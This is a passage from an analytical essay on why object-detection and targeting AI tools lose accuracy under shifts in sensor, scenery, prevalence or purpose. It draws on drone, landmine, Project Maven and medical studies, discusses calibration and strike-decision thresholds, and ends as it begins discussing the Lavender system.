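- LRDDv3 has 29,630 images that one drone took of others in the air. It shows heat in false colours, where the other two use shades of grey.

The researchers trained a separate copy of one detector, YOLOv8l, on each collection with identical settings, then tested every copy on every collection. Their main score is average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by its rectangle and the true one was at least a quarter of the total area the two covered.

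| Trained on | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

The worst results are close to total failure. At the threshold the researchers chose, the CST model missed 99.9 percent of the drones in LRDDv3, and nearly 98 percent of its reports there were false. The Hamburg model missed almost every drone and raised almost no false alarms, so an operator would have seen much the same screen as on a day with no drones. The false colours may be to blame, but the LRDDv3 images also differ in viewpoint and scenery, and Lenhard and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

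The CST and LRDDv3 models both scored higher on the Hamburg test than the model trained on Hamburg images. The CST model missed 64 percent of the drones, while the Hamburg model missed 76 percent. The LRDDv3 model did best in Hamburg despite having the smallest training set of the three, so the number of images doesn't explain its success. It also had the worst score on its own test, so a buyer comparing how each model did on its own test would have rejected it. Those scores depend on how hard each test is as well as on how good the model is.

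The local model did win when the researchers required a closer overlap between rectangles. They think this is partly because it had learned how the Hamburg labellers drew theirs. Some labellers had drawn tightly around a drone's body, while others had included its arms and blurred propellers. Part of the difference between collections therefore comes from the labelling rules rather than the images.

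The two Hamburg cameras allow a cleaner comparison because they filmed the same drones on the same flights, though from different viewpoints. A model trained on images from the sharper InfraTec camera scored 0.614 on FLIR images, almost the same as the 0.625 of a model trained on FLIR images. But the FLIR-trained model scored only 0.459 on InfraTec images, compared with 0.690 for the InfraTec-trained model. A successful switch from one sensor to another is poor evidence that the reverse switch will work.

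Processing inside the camera can cause detection errors even when the lens and sensor stay the same. A thermal sensor measures heat in thousands of steps, which the camera usually reduces to 256 shades for display. Most cameras adjust the shades for each frame to suit what is in view. In one Hamburg sequence, the contrast of the whole picture suddenly jumped, and the detector lost a drone it had been following, although the drone was still visible. Cameras also print times, headings or aiming marks on the picture. In the CST tests, single printed characters set off false detections, a sign that the model had learned to associate the lettering with drones. The makers of public collections seldom document such processing. A unit that changes a display setting could change the detector's input without knowing it.

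Even on its own collection, the CST model missed 54 percent of the drones. The misses were far from evenly spread:

| Condition in the CST test | Share of drones missed |
|---|---|
| Over water | 12% |
| Against the sky | 22% |
| In front of buildings | 64% |
| Over urban areas | 68% |
| Drone at a different temperature from its background | 38% |
| Drone at about the same temperature as its background | 65% |

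The model did badly on scenes with buildings even though they made up 43 percent of the training frames. The temperature effect matters for anyone who moves a thermal detector to a new climate, because weather and time of day can both bring a target close to the temperature of its background.

The model missed 71 percent of drones that covered less than 8 by 8 pixels, 34 percent of those between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32, and 69 percent of larger ones. It probably missed so many of the larger drones because the collection contained so few of them. Flying closer to a target would help a human observer, but it can make the target appear larger than those the detector learned from.

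### Mines in Italy and the United States

If a detector misses a landmine, the mine may stay in place until somebody steps on it. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector to find two types of mine lying on the surface. For training, they used other people's photographs of inert or imitation mines on grass and gravel in Italy. They then tested the detectors on new pictures from Italy and on pictures from the United States, which differed in vegetation, slope, camera angle, distance and the look of some of the mines.

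Average precision, with a required overlap of one half, was lower in the United States for every version, but it fell far more for some than for others.

| Detector | Score, Italy | Score, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 |
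| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.764 | 0.361 |

YOLOv12-Small scored highest of all 35 models on the Italian data but found only 40 percent of the American mines. RF-DETR-Large kept most of its accuracy and is one of the better examples of successful transfer, although it still missed about a third of the mines. It was also much slower, handling 22 images a second against YOLOv12-Small's 401 on the same powerful processor. A drone's onboard computer would have much less computing power.

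In the United States, D-FINE-XLarge missed 64 percent of the mines, even though 98 percent of its reports were correct, a higher share than in Italy. An operator who judged it only by its reports might not notice the failure.

The choice of detector made a large difference in the mine study but little in the thermal study. When Lenhard and colleagues trained seven versions of YOLO on CST and tested them on the same collection, the scores ranged only from 0.648 to 0.759. The two findings are compatible because the thermal study compared closely related detectors, all trained from scratch, while the mine study compared very different designs that had already learned from large general collections of images. RF-DETR-Large builds on DINOv2, a model that learned visual features without human labels, which may have given it more reliable cues. But a smaller version built the same way fell from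 0.848 to 0.600, and the mine study doesn't establish which part of the design helped.

This dataset also shows that a bad result in a new setting isn't always caused by the setting. The original release swapped the names of the two mine types in the American labels, so a detector that named a mine correctly was marked wrong. Five YOLOv8 models trained on those labels averaged about 10 percent in the United States. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the names and regraded the same detections, the average rose to 35 percent. After they redrew the labels throughout the dataset and retrained the models, it was 43 percent, compared with 88 percent in Italy. That is still a severe loss, but the swapped names accounted for much of the original drop.

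### Separating the causes

Almost everything changed at once between Italy and the United States, so that test can't show how much of the damage came from the vegetation and how much from the camera angle. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by generating images. With funding from the US Army's research laboratory, they had Google's image generator, Imagen 3, draw overhead scenes with a chosen setting, season and weather, then edit some of them to change only one of these conditions. This produced 5,453 images with 304 combinations of conditions. Other AI models proposed rectangles around the vehicles, and a person approved only 58.5 percent of them.

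The researchers then tested three kinds of vehicle detector, each trained separately on three collections of real aerial photographs, for nine pairings in all. All nine were weak on city scenes, seven on industrial scenes and two on deserts. As a check, the researchers added a few thousand real photographs of the weak scene types to the training data, and eight of the nine pairings improved noticeably, by up to 13 percentage points.

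This is better evidence about causes than a comparison between two countries, but it has limits. A scene type counted as weak if its score fell just one point below the detector's overall score, and the overall scores were already high, between 81 and 94 percent. The gains were measured on artificial images. Changing a desert into a city also combines several possible causes, because it adds shadows, rooftops and rows of parked cars together. The study varied the season and the weather but concentrated its diagnosis on scene type, so it adds little about snow or rain.

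This finding is consistent with the thermal results. Two teams using different sensors and targets both found that built-up areas were hard for detectors, even those trained on many images of such areas. A unit that moves a detector from open country into a town should expect it to perform worse, even if nothing else changes.

### Maven's accuracy in public

The best public record of how a military detector performs in new surroundings comes from Project Maven, and it consists of a few percentages, most of them old. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes the first trial, in December 2017, on video from small ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After about eight days and six updates, accuracy had risen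 to around 80 percent.

The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, the same region where it was first used. Even so, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that the new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. He considered the first five days in a real location essential for refining the algorithm. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to one place after a week of tuning there. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* soon repeated it alongside plans to use the algorithm with larger drones, satellites and radar.

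Later moves to new places went worse. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Americans collected more satellite images, including some of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but that took time, and delays are most harmful to an army in the opening days of a war.

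Another move changed the sensor, the target and the surroundings at once. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how developers took Maven algorithms that had looked for things like tanks in satellite images and reworked them to find Chinese warships from drones. They fed the models a huge amount of new imagery from the Pacific, and in 2025 they could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff software that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, though accuracy was still well below what they wanted. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking. Input shift was not the only cause of the disappointing results, because the project was also held back by late deliveries and was hard to fit to many kinds of drone.

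The most frequently quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from XVIII Airborne Corps test results that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and human analysts 84 percent. Air Force Times adds that Maven's figure dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. (A separate Air Force targeting tool had managed only about 25 percent in real conditions in 2021.) Air Force Times, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* (a summary of the Bloomberg report) and Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) all describe the figures as covering objects in general. None of the three breaks them down by type of object, so a commander can't learn from them how well Maven found tanks, launchers or trucks.

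They also don't define "correctly". Maven missed four objects in ten if it means recall, but if it means precision, four in ten of its reports were wrong, which would need a different remedy. These accounts also give no human figure for bad weather. Snow and fog make people worse at this job too, so comparing Maven's 30 percent with the analysts' 84 percent would be a mistake. According to Manson, members of the Maven team also objected to such comparisons because software can search far more ground than any person could.

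No newer test results are public. Kane and Chaudhry, who want Congress to pay for independent testing, wrote in August 2026 that nobody outside the programme could say whether the gap between Maven and human analysts had closed, widened or reversed. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now, because two years is a long time in this field and the models have had a lot of new imagery to learn from.

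The public experiments can't fill this gap, because they provide no percentage that anyone could apply to Maven. Armed forces have images, labels and sensors that researchers do not, and one contract for labelling alone is worth $700 million. The thermal benchmark also graded each frame separately, so a drone that the model missed in one frame and found in the next still counted as a miss, whereas a working system with a tracker might have followed it. Those differences suggest that a classified detector could do much better than the public ones. But the experiments may also have been easier than military use, since nobody in Hamburg was trying to hide the drones from the camera and the Italian mines were not under fresh snow. The experiments are still good evidence that the same model can go from useful to nearly useless when the sensor or the scenery changes, and that its score in the original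 conditions does not predict which changes it will handle well.

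## Why the original metrics can still look sound

A test score can be correctly calculated and honestly reported, yet still mislead people once the tool is used in a new setting. The test may have had a different mix of weather, or far more targets, than the new setting. Developers may have checked the reliability of the tool's confidence scores only on familiar images. Sometimes the figure people quote measures the tool's speed rather than its accuracy.

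### Averages

Suppose a truck detector is right on 90 percent of clear images and 30 percent of snowy ones. Its test set is 95 percent clear and 5 percent snowy, so its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%.

On a front where 60 percent of the images are snowy, the same detector's accuracy is

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 30% = 54%.

The original test gave snow so little weight that even a detector that was wrong on every snowy image would have scored 85.5 percent.

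Anyone with separate figures for clear and snowy images can do this calculation before moving the tool, but the snow figure may be imprecise. If the test had 1,000 images, only 50 showed snow. The 95 percent margin of error is then about 2 percentage points for the overall score but 13 for the snow score. Accuracy on the new front could therefore be anywhere from about 46 to 62 percent, even though the published average looked precise.

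An average can also lead developers to choose the wrong version of a tool. If an update raises accuracy on clear images to 93 percent and lowers it on snowy ones to 10 percent, the test score rises from 87 to 89 percent, but accuracy on the snowy front falls from 54 to 43 percent.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a similar reversal in experiments with two image collections, one of them satellite pictures. Models that do better on familiar images usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. But when many training labels were wrong and the models had learned to reproduce the errors, models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The usual pattern held when the labels were clean or when training stopped early. Label errors are common enough for this to matter, as the swapped names in the landmine photographs showed.

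Testers can publish a score for each condition, but only for conditions that somebody recorded. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded facts, such as the patient's race or the direction of the X-ray, and from 61 to 92 percent across groups that the researchers discovered in the data. Some of the wider spread may exist only because enlarged hearts were much more common in some groups than in others, from 8 to 61 percent of images. Even so, a breakdown by the available records would have missed the worst group. A military test log will probably include the weather and the time of day but may omit a dirty lens or the strength of the video compression.

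### Prevalence

Precision can fall sharply even when a tool's error rates stay the same. To see why, suppose the tool examines N items. Let π be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate.

- There are πN real targets, and the tool flags a share *r* of them, which gives π*r*N correct flags.
- There are (1 − π)N other items, and the tool flags a share *f* of them, which gives (1 − π)*f*N false alarms.

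Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels out, leaving

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

With a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, a million items produce these results:

| Prevalence | Real targets | Correct flags | Missed targets | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
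| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |

The number of false alarms barely changes between the top and bottom rows. Precision falls because there are far fewer real targets. To find ten trucks, an analyst opens about 11 reports at 10 percent prevalence and about 121 at 0.1 percent.

Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the tool gets right, moves in the opposite direction. It rises from 98.1 percent in the top row to 99.0 percent in the bottom row, because nearly all the tiles are now empty and the tool classifies empty tiles well. A commander who asked only for the accuracy figure would think the tool had improved, but a tool that never flagged anything would score even higher in the bottom row, at 99.9 percent.

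Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, derives the same formula for systems that screen whole populations, and also gives it as odds:

odds that a flagged item is a target = (*r* / *f*) × (π / (1 − π)).

A flag multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*, which is 90 here. That is enough when the odds start at 1 to 9, but not at 1 to 999. To keep precision at 91 percent in the bottom row with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to drop from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm in 11,100 empty tiles. A test with 9,000 empty tiles is too small to show whether a tool achieves that rate.

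Hospitals already use tools with this problem. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a study of software that alerts radiologists to aortic dissection, a tear in the body's largest artery. The software detected 85.4 percent of cases and raised no alert on 98.9 percent of the scans without it. But only 0.3 percent of patients had the condition, so just 21.1 percent of the alerts were correct. (The formula gives about 19 percent, and rounding in the published figures can explain the difference.) About four false alerts for every real one might be acceptable when the condition is often fatal and a radiologist can quickly check the scan, but not if each alert led directly to surgery.

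A false positive rate that seems negligible can still be too high for searching a large population. Pollanen's main example is a hypothetical system that checks each person against 1,000 signs of suspicion, such as places visited or transactions made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching any one sign, and so matches five on average. About 0.023 percent of innocent people match at least 15. That rate is far higher than the chance of matching 15 signs chosen in advance, about 3 in 10³⁵, because the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. A city with a million innocent people would therefore produce about 226 false alerts. If the city also had ten real targets and the system flagged them all, only about 4 percent of its flags would be right.

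This is a mathematical model, not a measurement of a real system. Pollanen assumes that the signs are independent, which they seldom are. People who visit one suspicious place often visit the one next door, and such correlations tend to produce more false alerts. The model also shows that searching a large population can work when the chance of a false match is small enough. A standard DNA profile has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching the wrong person, so even a database of a million people should produce almost no false matches.

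The problem would show up in a tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but developers rarely publish it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that the major studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial typically report AUC, but rarely the precision at the threshold courts use. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. It does not depend on how common targets are, so a tool can keep an excellent AUC even when targets are so rare that most of its flags are wrong.

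Prevalence can also change in the tool's favour. A detector that produced mostly false alarms in a quiet district may become quite precise on a busy supply route, even though its software has not changed. Users who dismissed it in the quiet district might be wrong to do so on the supply route.

### Confidence

Many tools attach a score to every report, and users may hope that low scores will warn them when a tool is out of its depth. That depends on calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the items that it gives a score of *s*, a share *s* really are targets:

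P(target | score = *s*) = *s*.

The usual measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the model's answers into bands by confidence and, for each band, calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. For example, a band with an average confidence of 0.9 in which 25 percent of the answers were right has a gap of 0.65. Researchers then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A score of zero means perfect calibration by this measure.

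A change in prevalence is enough to make a detector miscalibrated, even if trucks and empty fields look the same as before. Suppose a detector is well calibrated where 10 percent of tiles contain a truck, and it gives one tile a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Where only 0.1 percent of tiles contain a truck, the starting odds are 111 times lower. The detector still gives an identical tile a score of 0.8, but the correct odds are 4 to 111, a probability of about 3.5 percent.

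This error is fairly easy to correct. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues adjusted scores in 30 medical image tasks, ranging from X-rays to microscopy. Their method needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no labelled images from the new setting, and it kept calibration error close to zero even when one class was ten times as common as another. A later version of the work, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), found that the prevalence could be estimated reliably from data. However, the imbalance in the truck example is much larger, at 999 to 1, and there a small error in the estimated prevalence could double or halve the corrected probability.

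Unfamiliar images cause an error that is harder to correct. In its last step, a typical detector adds up the evidence for a truck into a total, *z*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). These scores are often too high even on familiar images, so developers commonly use temperature scaling, which divides every total by a constant chosen to make the scores match how often the detector is right on a familiar test set. For example, dividing a total of 4 by 2 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88.

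A snow-covered shed whose straight edges and dark gaps also add up to 4 would get the same score of 0.88. The formula has no term for how much an image differs from the training images, and the developers chose the constant without seeing any sheds in snow. The score means "right 88 percent of the time" only for the kind of images used to set the constant.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, gave a public example of this, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. In the test he described, an experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe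 about 25 percent of the time" in the new conditions, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets.

The low accuracy is unsurprising because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The confidence figure is more worrying, because a user who saw only the scores would have had little reason to doubt the program. But the account is brief and omits the number of images and the definition of a right answer. The 90 percent could be the program's average score, or the share of its answers that it gave with high confidence. The result is also five years old and comes from an experimental program, so it illustrates the problem but is not an estimate of how current Air Force tools perform.

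Later research has found that the problem persists in newer models, though some methods reduce it. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), most researchers had long tested calibration methods only on the kind of data used to fit them. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections applied after training worked well on familiar and mildly degraded images but sometimes made calibration worse on severely shifted ones.

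*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is closer to ISR work because it studied large models trained on satellite images. In one test under heavy simulated cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The researchers had fitted the correction on clear images, as a developer without cloudy ones would have to. Averaging several models' answers reduced the error somewhat but left it large. A different final step, based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process, did better, roughly halving the overconfidence at about the same accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers have to design for calibration under shift and measure it, because corrections added afterwards won't reliably provide it.

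Two training methods also show some progress. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a calibration error of 2.4 percent on tissue images with a real shift, the lowest of the methods compared, and competitive results on satellite images. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had lower error than most alternatives at every level of artificial image damage. Larger models trained on more data may also help, since *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which they tended to be more accurate and better calibrated after a shift. A modern military detector may therefore be much less overconfident than the 2021 program was, but its developers would need to test it on shifted images to find out.

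Ideally, a tool would recognise an unfamiliar image and decline to answer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects AI-generated images by combining five scores from three existing detectors. The researchers planned for components that returned no score, but found even those difficult to handle. The system scored 94.7 percent on 2,000 photographs of faces, but on 80 screenshots the researchers could not distinguish its performance from chance. Eighty images is a small sample, and differences in how the real and fake faces had been compressed may have inflated the first result. Still, none of the detectors declined to score any of the 2,080 images, including the screenshots, on which they were close to guessing.

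The system also gave confident answers when most of its input was missing. With four of the five scores absent and the remaining detector indicating a real photograph, it returned a 99.85 percent probability that the image was AI-generated. Its final stage had not been trained on examples with missing scores, so it used arbitrary defaults. Singh and colleagues found that a simple rule requiring answers from at least two different kinds of detector would have prevented the failures they saw. Military platforms that merge radar, video and intercepts could have a similar weakness if they move to a theatre where one of those sources is unavailable. A high score from such a platform may reflect how it handles missing data rather than evidence about the target.

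A unit also cannot safely use a tool's average confidence to estimate its accuracy in a new place. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites a finding that such estimates get worse under natural shifts in the data, which is when a unit would most want them.

### Speed in place of correctness

Speed is easier to measure than correctness because timing a tool doesn't require knowing the right answers. Speed is therefore often the only measurement available when a tool is put to a new use.

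The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) gives an example. The centre, which helps commanders avoid harming civilians, added its own knowledge base to AskSage, an AI platform that the Army already used for general work. It then worked with a company to connect this assistant to the Maven Smart System for a trial at a Scarlet Dragon exercise. With the assistant, civil affairs staff there validated information about the civilian environment in 97 percent less time.

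The report doesn't give how often the validated information was correct, the original time, the number of items or the standard for calling an item valid. Suppose an officer used to spend 100 minutes checking a building list that contained ten errors, and found nine of them. With the assistant, the officer takes three minutes, which is 97 percent less time whether the officer now finds all ten errors or none.

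The 97 percent figure has already encouraged further reuse. After the demonstration, three other Army corps asked for enhanced versions of the assistant to improve "targeting and operational decisions", a broader purpose than checking civilian data. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) also broadens the figure's meaning, describing it as time saved in producing civilian assessments, although the official report mentions only validating information.

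Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, correctly object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. They also ask why the military was not already using such tools if the tools really protect civilians. This objection is weaker because the assistant was a prototype.

The time saved could still be valuable. If staff have time to check only a few sites before a strike, a faster method might let them check every site, and a quick check with some errors may protect more people than no check at all. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, a map layer of civilian information in Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". But these benefits would be hard to confirm from results in the field. The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, and the Pentagon ended the project to build a standard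 database of civilian harm.

An Air Force planning exercise called DASH-2 shows how much a speed figure can change when it includes the time spent checking the output. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

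Somebody has to check which plans are workable. If checking any plan takes five minutes, each AI plan takes about five minutes in total and each human plan a little over ten. The AI's speed advantage falls from 400 times to about two, before accounting for the plans that the checker rejects. The five-minute figure is hypothetical, and software might do some of the checking. But a huge gain at one step may be a modest gain for the whole job, so a commander needs to know the number of workable plans per hour.

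People can also treat a readiness rating as evidence that a tool is correct. The US military rates new technology on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The rating describes how far development has progressed, and the scale was designed mainly for hardware. A radio that works in one desert will probably work in another, but it is much less safe to assume this of a model that detects trucks.

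### Which figures carry over

Recall and the false positive rate carry over to a new setting when only the prevalence of trucks changes. The trucks must look as they did before, and so must the things that aren't trucks. In symbols, p(*x* | *y*) stays fixed while p(*y*) changes, unlike in a pure input shift.

AUC also stays the same under this condition, as does balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of non-targets that the tool correctly passes over. Godau and colleagues confirmed this in their medical tasks by changing only how common each class was, keeping the models and the kinds of image the same. But for models with uncorrected scores, ordinary accuracy on a balanced test set differed from accuracy in the simulated new setting by as much as 18 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed by as much as 46 points.

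A threshold chosen for the old prevalence may also be wrong for the new one. Godau and colleagues recommend comparing thresholds by expected cost, calculated with the new prevalence:

expected cost per item = π(1 − *r*) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)*f* × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm. The current threshold gives a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, while a stricter one gives 70 percent and 0.1 percent. For a million items, with one false alarm as the unit of cost, the totals are:

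| Prevalence | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 209,000 | 600,900 |
| 0.1% | 11,990 | 6,999 |

The current threshold is much better where trucks are common, and the stricter one is better where they are rare. A unit can work this out from the old test results and a rough estimate of the new prevalence, without changing the model. The factor of 20 is a judgement, though, and it may change when the tool is reused, because a false alarm that wastes a minute of an analyst's time in one use could lead to a strike in another.

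The condition that everything looks the same often doesn't hold. A medical test's error rates can vary with the patients who take it, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in patients with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. If 10 percent of each group had the disease, a positive result would be right about 65 percent of the time in the first group and 30 percent in the second.

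The same thing could easily happen to a truck detector. An army with few trucks in a district may hide them under trees, so recall falls along with prevalence. If the district is also full of tractors, the false positive rate rises. With a recall of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent, precision at 0.1 percent prevalence is about 2 percent, compared with 8 percent under the old error rates.

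For systems that score people, the false positive rate can depend on how closely the authorities already watch a place. Pollanen compares two imaginary neighbourhoods with 100,000 innocent residents each. The system checks 100 signs and flags anyone who matches at least three. Residents have a 0.5 percent chance of matching each sign in one neighbourhood and a 2 percent chance in the other, which is under heavier surveillance. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second. Because a fourfold increase in the chance of matching each sign produces 23 times as many false alerts, a false positive rate measured in the lightly watched neighbourhood would greatly understate the rate in the other.

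The figures that carry over therefore depend on what has changed:

| What changes | What carries over | What needs recalculating | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the targets are | Recall, false positive rate, AUC, balanced accuracy | Precision, overall accuracy, F1, calibration, best threshold | The appearance of targets and of non-targets |
| The mix of conditions already in the test | Accuracy within each condition | Overall accuracy | The character of each condition, such as the kind of snow |
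| The sensor, or conditions that the test lacked | Possibly processing speed | Nothing can be recalculated from the old results | The computer and image size, for speed |

A unit may not know which row describes its situation. It can estimate prevalence by having an analyst check a few hundred randomly chosen images, although if only one in a thousand contains a truck, the sample may well contain none. It is harder to judge by eye whether the trucks still look the same to the detector, as the thermal cameras showed, so the unit needs at least a small test on labelled local images.

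None of these rows covers a change in what the tool is used to determine, because adjusting for prevalence or weather cannot make a test of finding trucks measure how well the tool identifies lawful targets.

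## From finding objects to choosing targets

An analyst can usually tell from an image whether an object is a truck, but whether the truck is a lawful target depends on facts that the image may not contain. According to a published summary of their procedures (IDF (2024)), the Israel Defense Forces allow strikes on objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use. People can be targeted only if they belong to an organised armed group or are taking a direct part in hostilities. A bakery's truck might therefore qualify while it is carrying shells, but not after it goes back to delivering bread. The commander also has to consider who will be near the truck when the bomb lands.

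The people who labeled the training data drew rectangles around trucks and recorded what each object was, but not who owned it, what it carried or who was sitting in the back. A detector trained on those labels can't learn the difference between a lawful target and any other truck.

Suppose a well-calibrated detector assigns a 95 percent probability that an object is a truck, and 30 percent of the trucks on that road carry military supplies. If the two kinds of truck look alike from the air, the chance that this object is a truck carrying military supplies is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29 percent. A perfect detector would raise it only to 30 percent. To tell which kind it is, the unit needs evidence about the cargo, such as an intercepted call or a video of the truck leaving a depot.

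A score computed from a person's data doesn't establish that the person is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch (2024) objects that software that scores people this way uses criteria an algorithm has found instead of those in the laws of war, which presume that a person is a civilian. For example, changing phones often may be statistically associated with militancy, but it isn't participation in hostilities.

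### How certain is certain enough

Using a tool to choose targets also changes the threshold it needs. Let *p* be the probability that an item is a real target, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)F. Not acting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

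(1 − *p*)F < *p*M,

which rearranges to

*p* > F / (F + M).

How probable a detection must be before someone acts on it depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, a standard result usually credited to Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose a detector searches video and shows clips to an analyst. If missing a truck is 20 times as bad as wasting a minute of the analyst's time, the threshold for showing a clip is 1/21, or about 5 percent. When the action is a strike, the false alarm may be the worse error. If hitting the wrong truck is 20 times as bad as letting the right one go, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95 percent.

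A clip with a 30 percent chance of showing a target is worth an analyst's time but is far too uncertain to justify a strike. If a unit starts striking based on the tool's reports and leaves the threshold at 5 percent, about 19 in 20 of the reports that only just pass will be wrong.

The rule assumes that *p* is a true probability. If a badly calibrated tool reports 96 percent for items that are targets 80 percent of the time, they will pass a 95 percent threshold that they should fail. The rule also considers only striking or holding back, but it is often possible to look again. With F = 20 and M = 1, the expected loss at *p* = 0.96 is 0.80 for striking and 0.96 for holding back. A reliable check with an expected loss below 0.80, including the loss from delay, is better than either, even though the report has passed the threshold.

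A further assumption is that correct decisions cost nothing, which is seldom true of a bomb dropped near other people. If the strike would do harm *h* to bystanders whether or not the target is the right one, the condition becomes

*p* > (F + *h*) / (F + M).

When *h* is greater than M, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so no amount of certainty about the target is enough to justify a strike. Nobody can really say how many missed militants would be as bad as a dead family, and the law involves more than this calculation. But anyone who sets a threshold for strikes has accepted some ratio between the two kinds of error, even if they haven't written it down.

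### How Lavender's purpose changed

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, gives the most detailed public account of such a change. It concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war.

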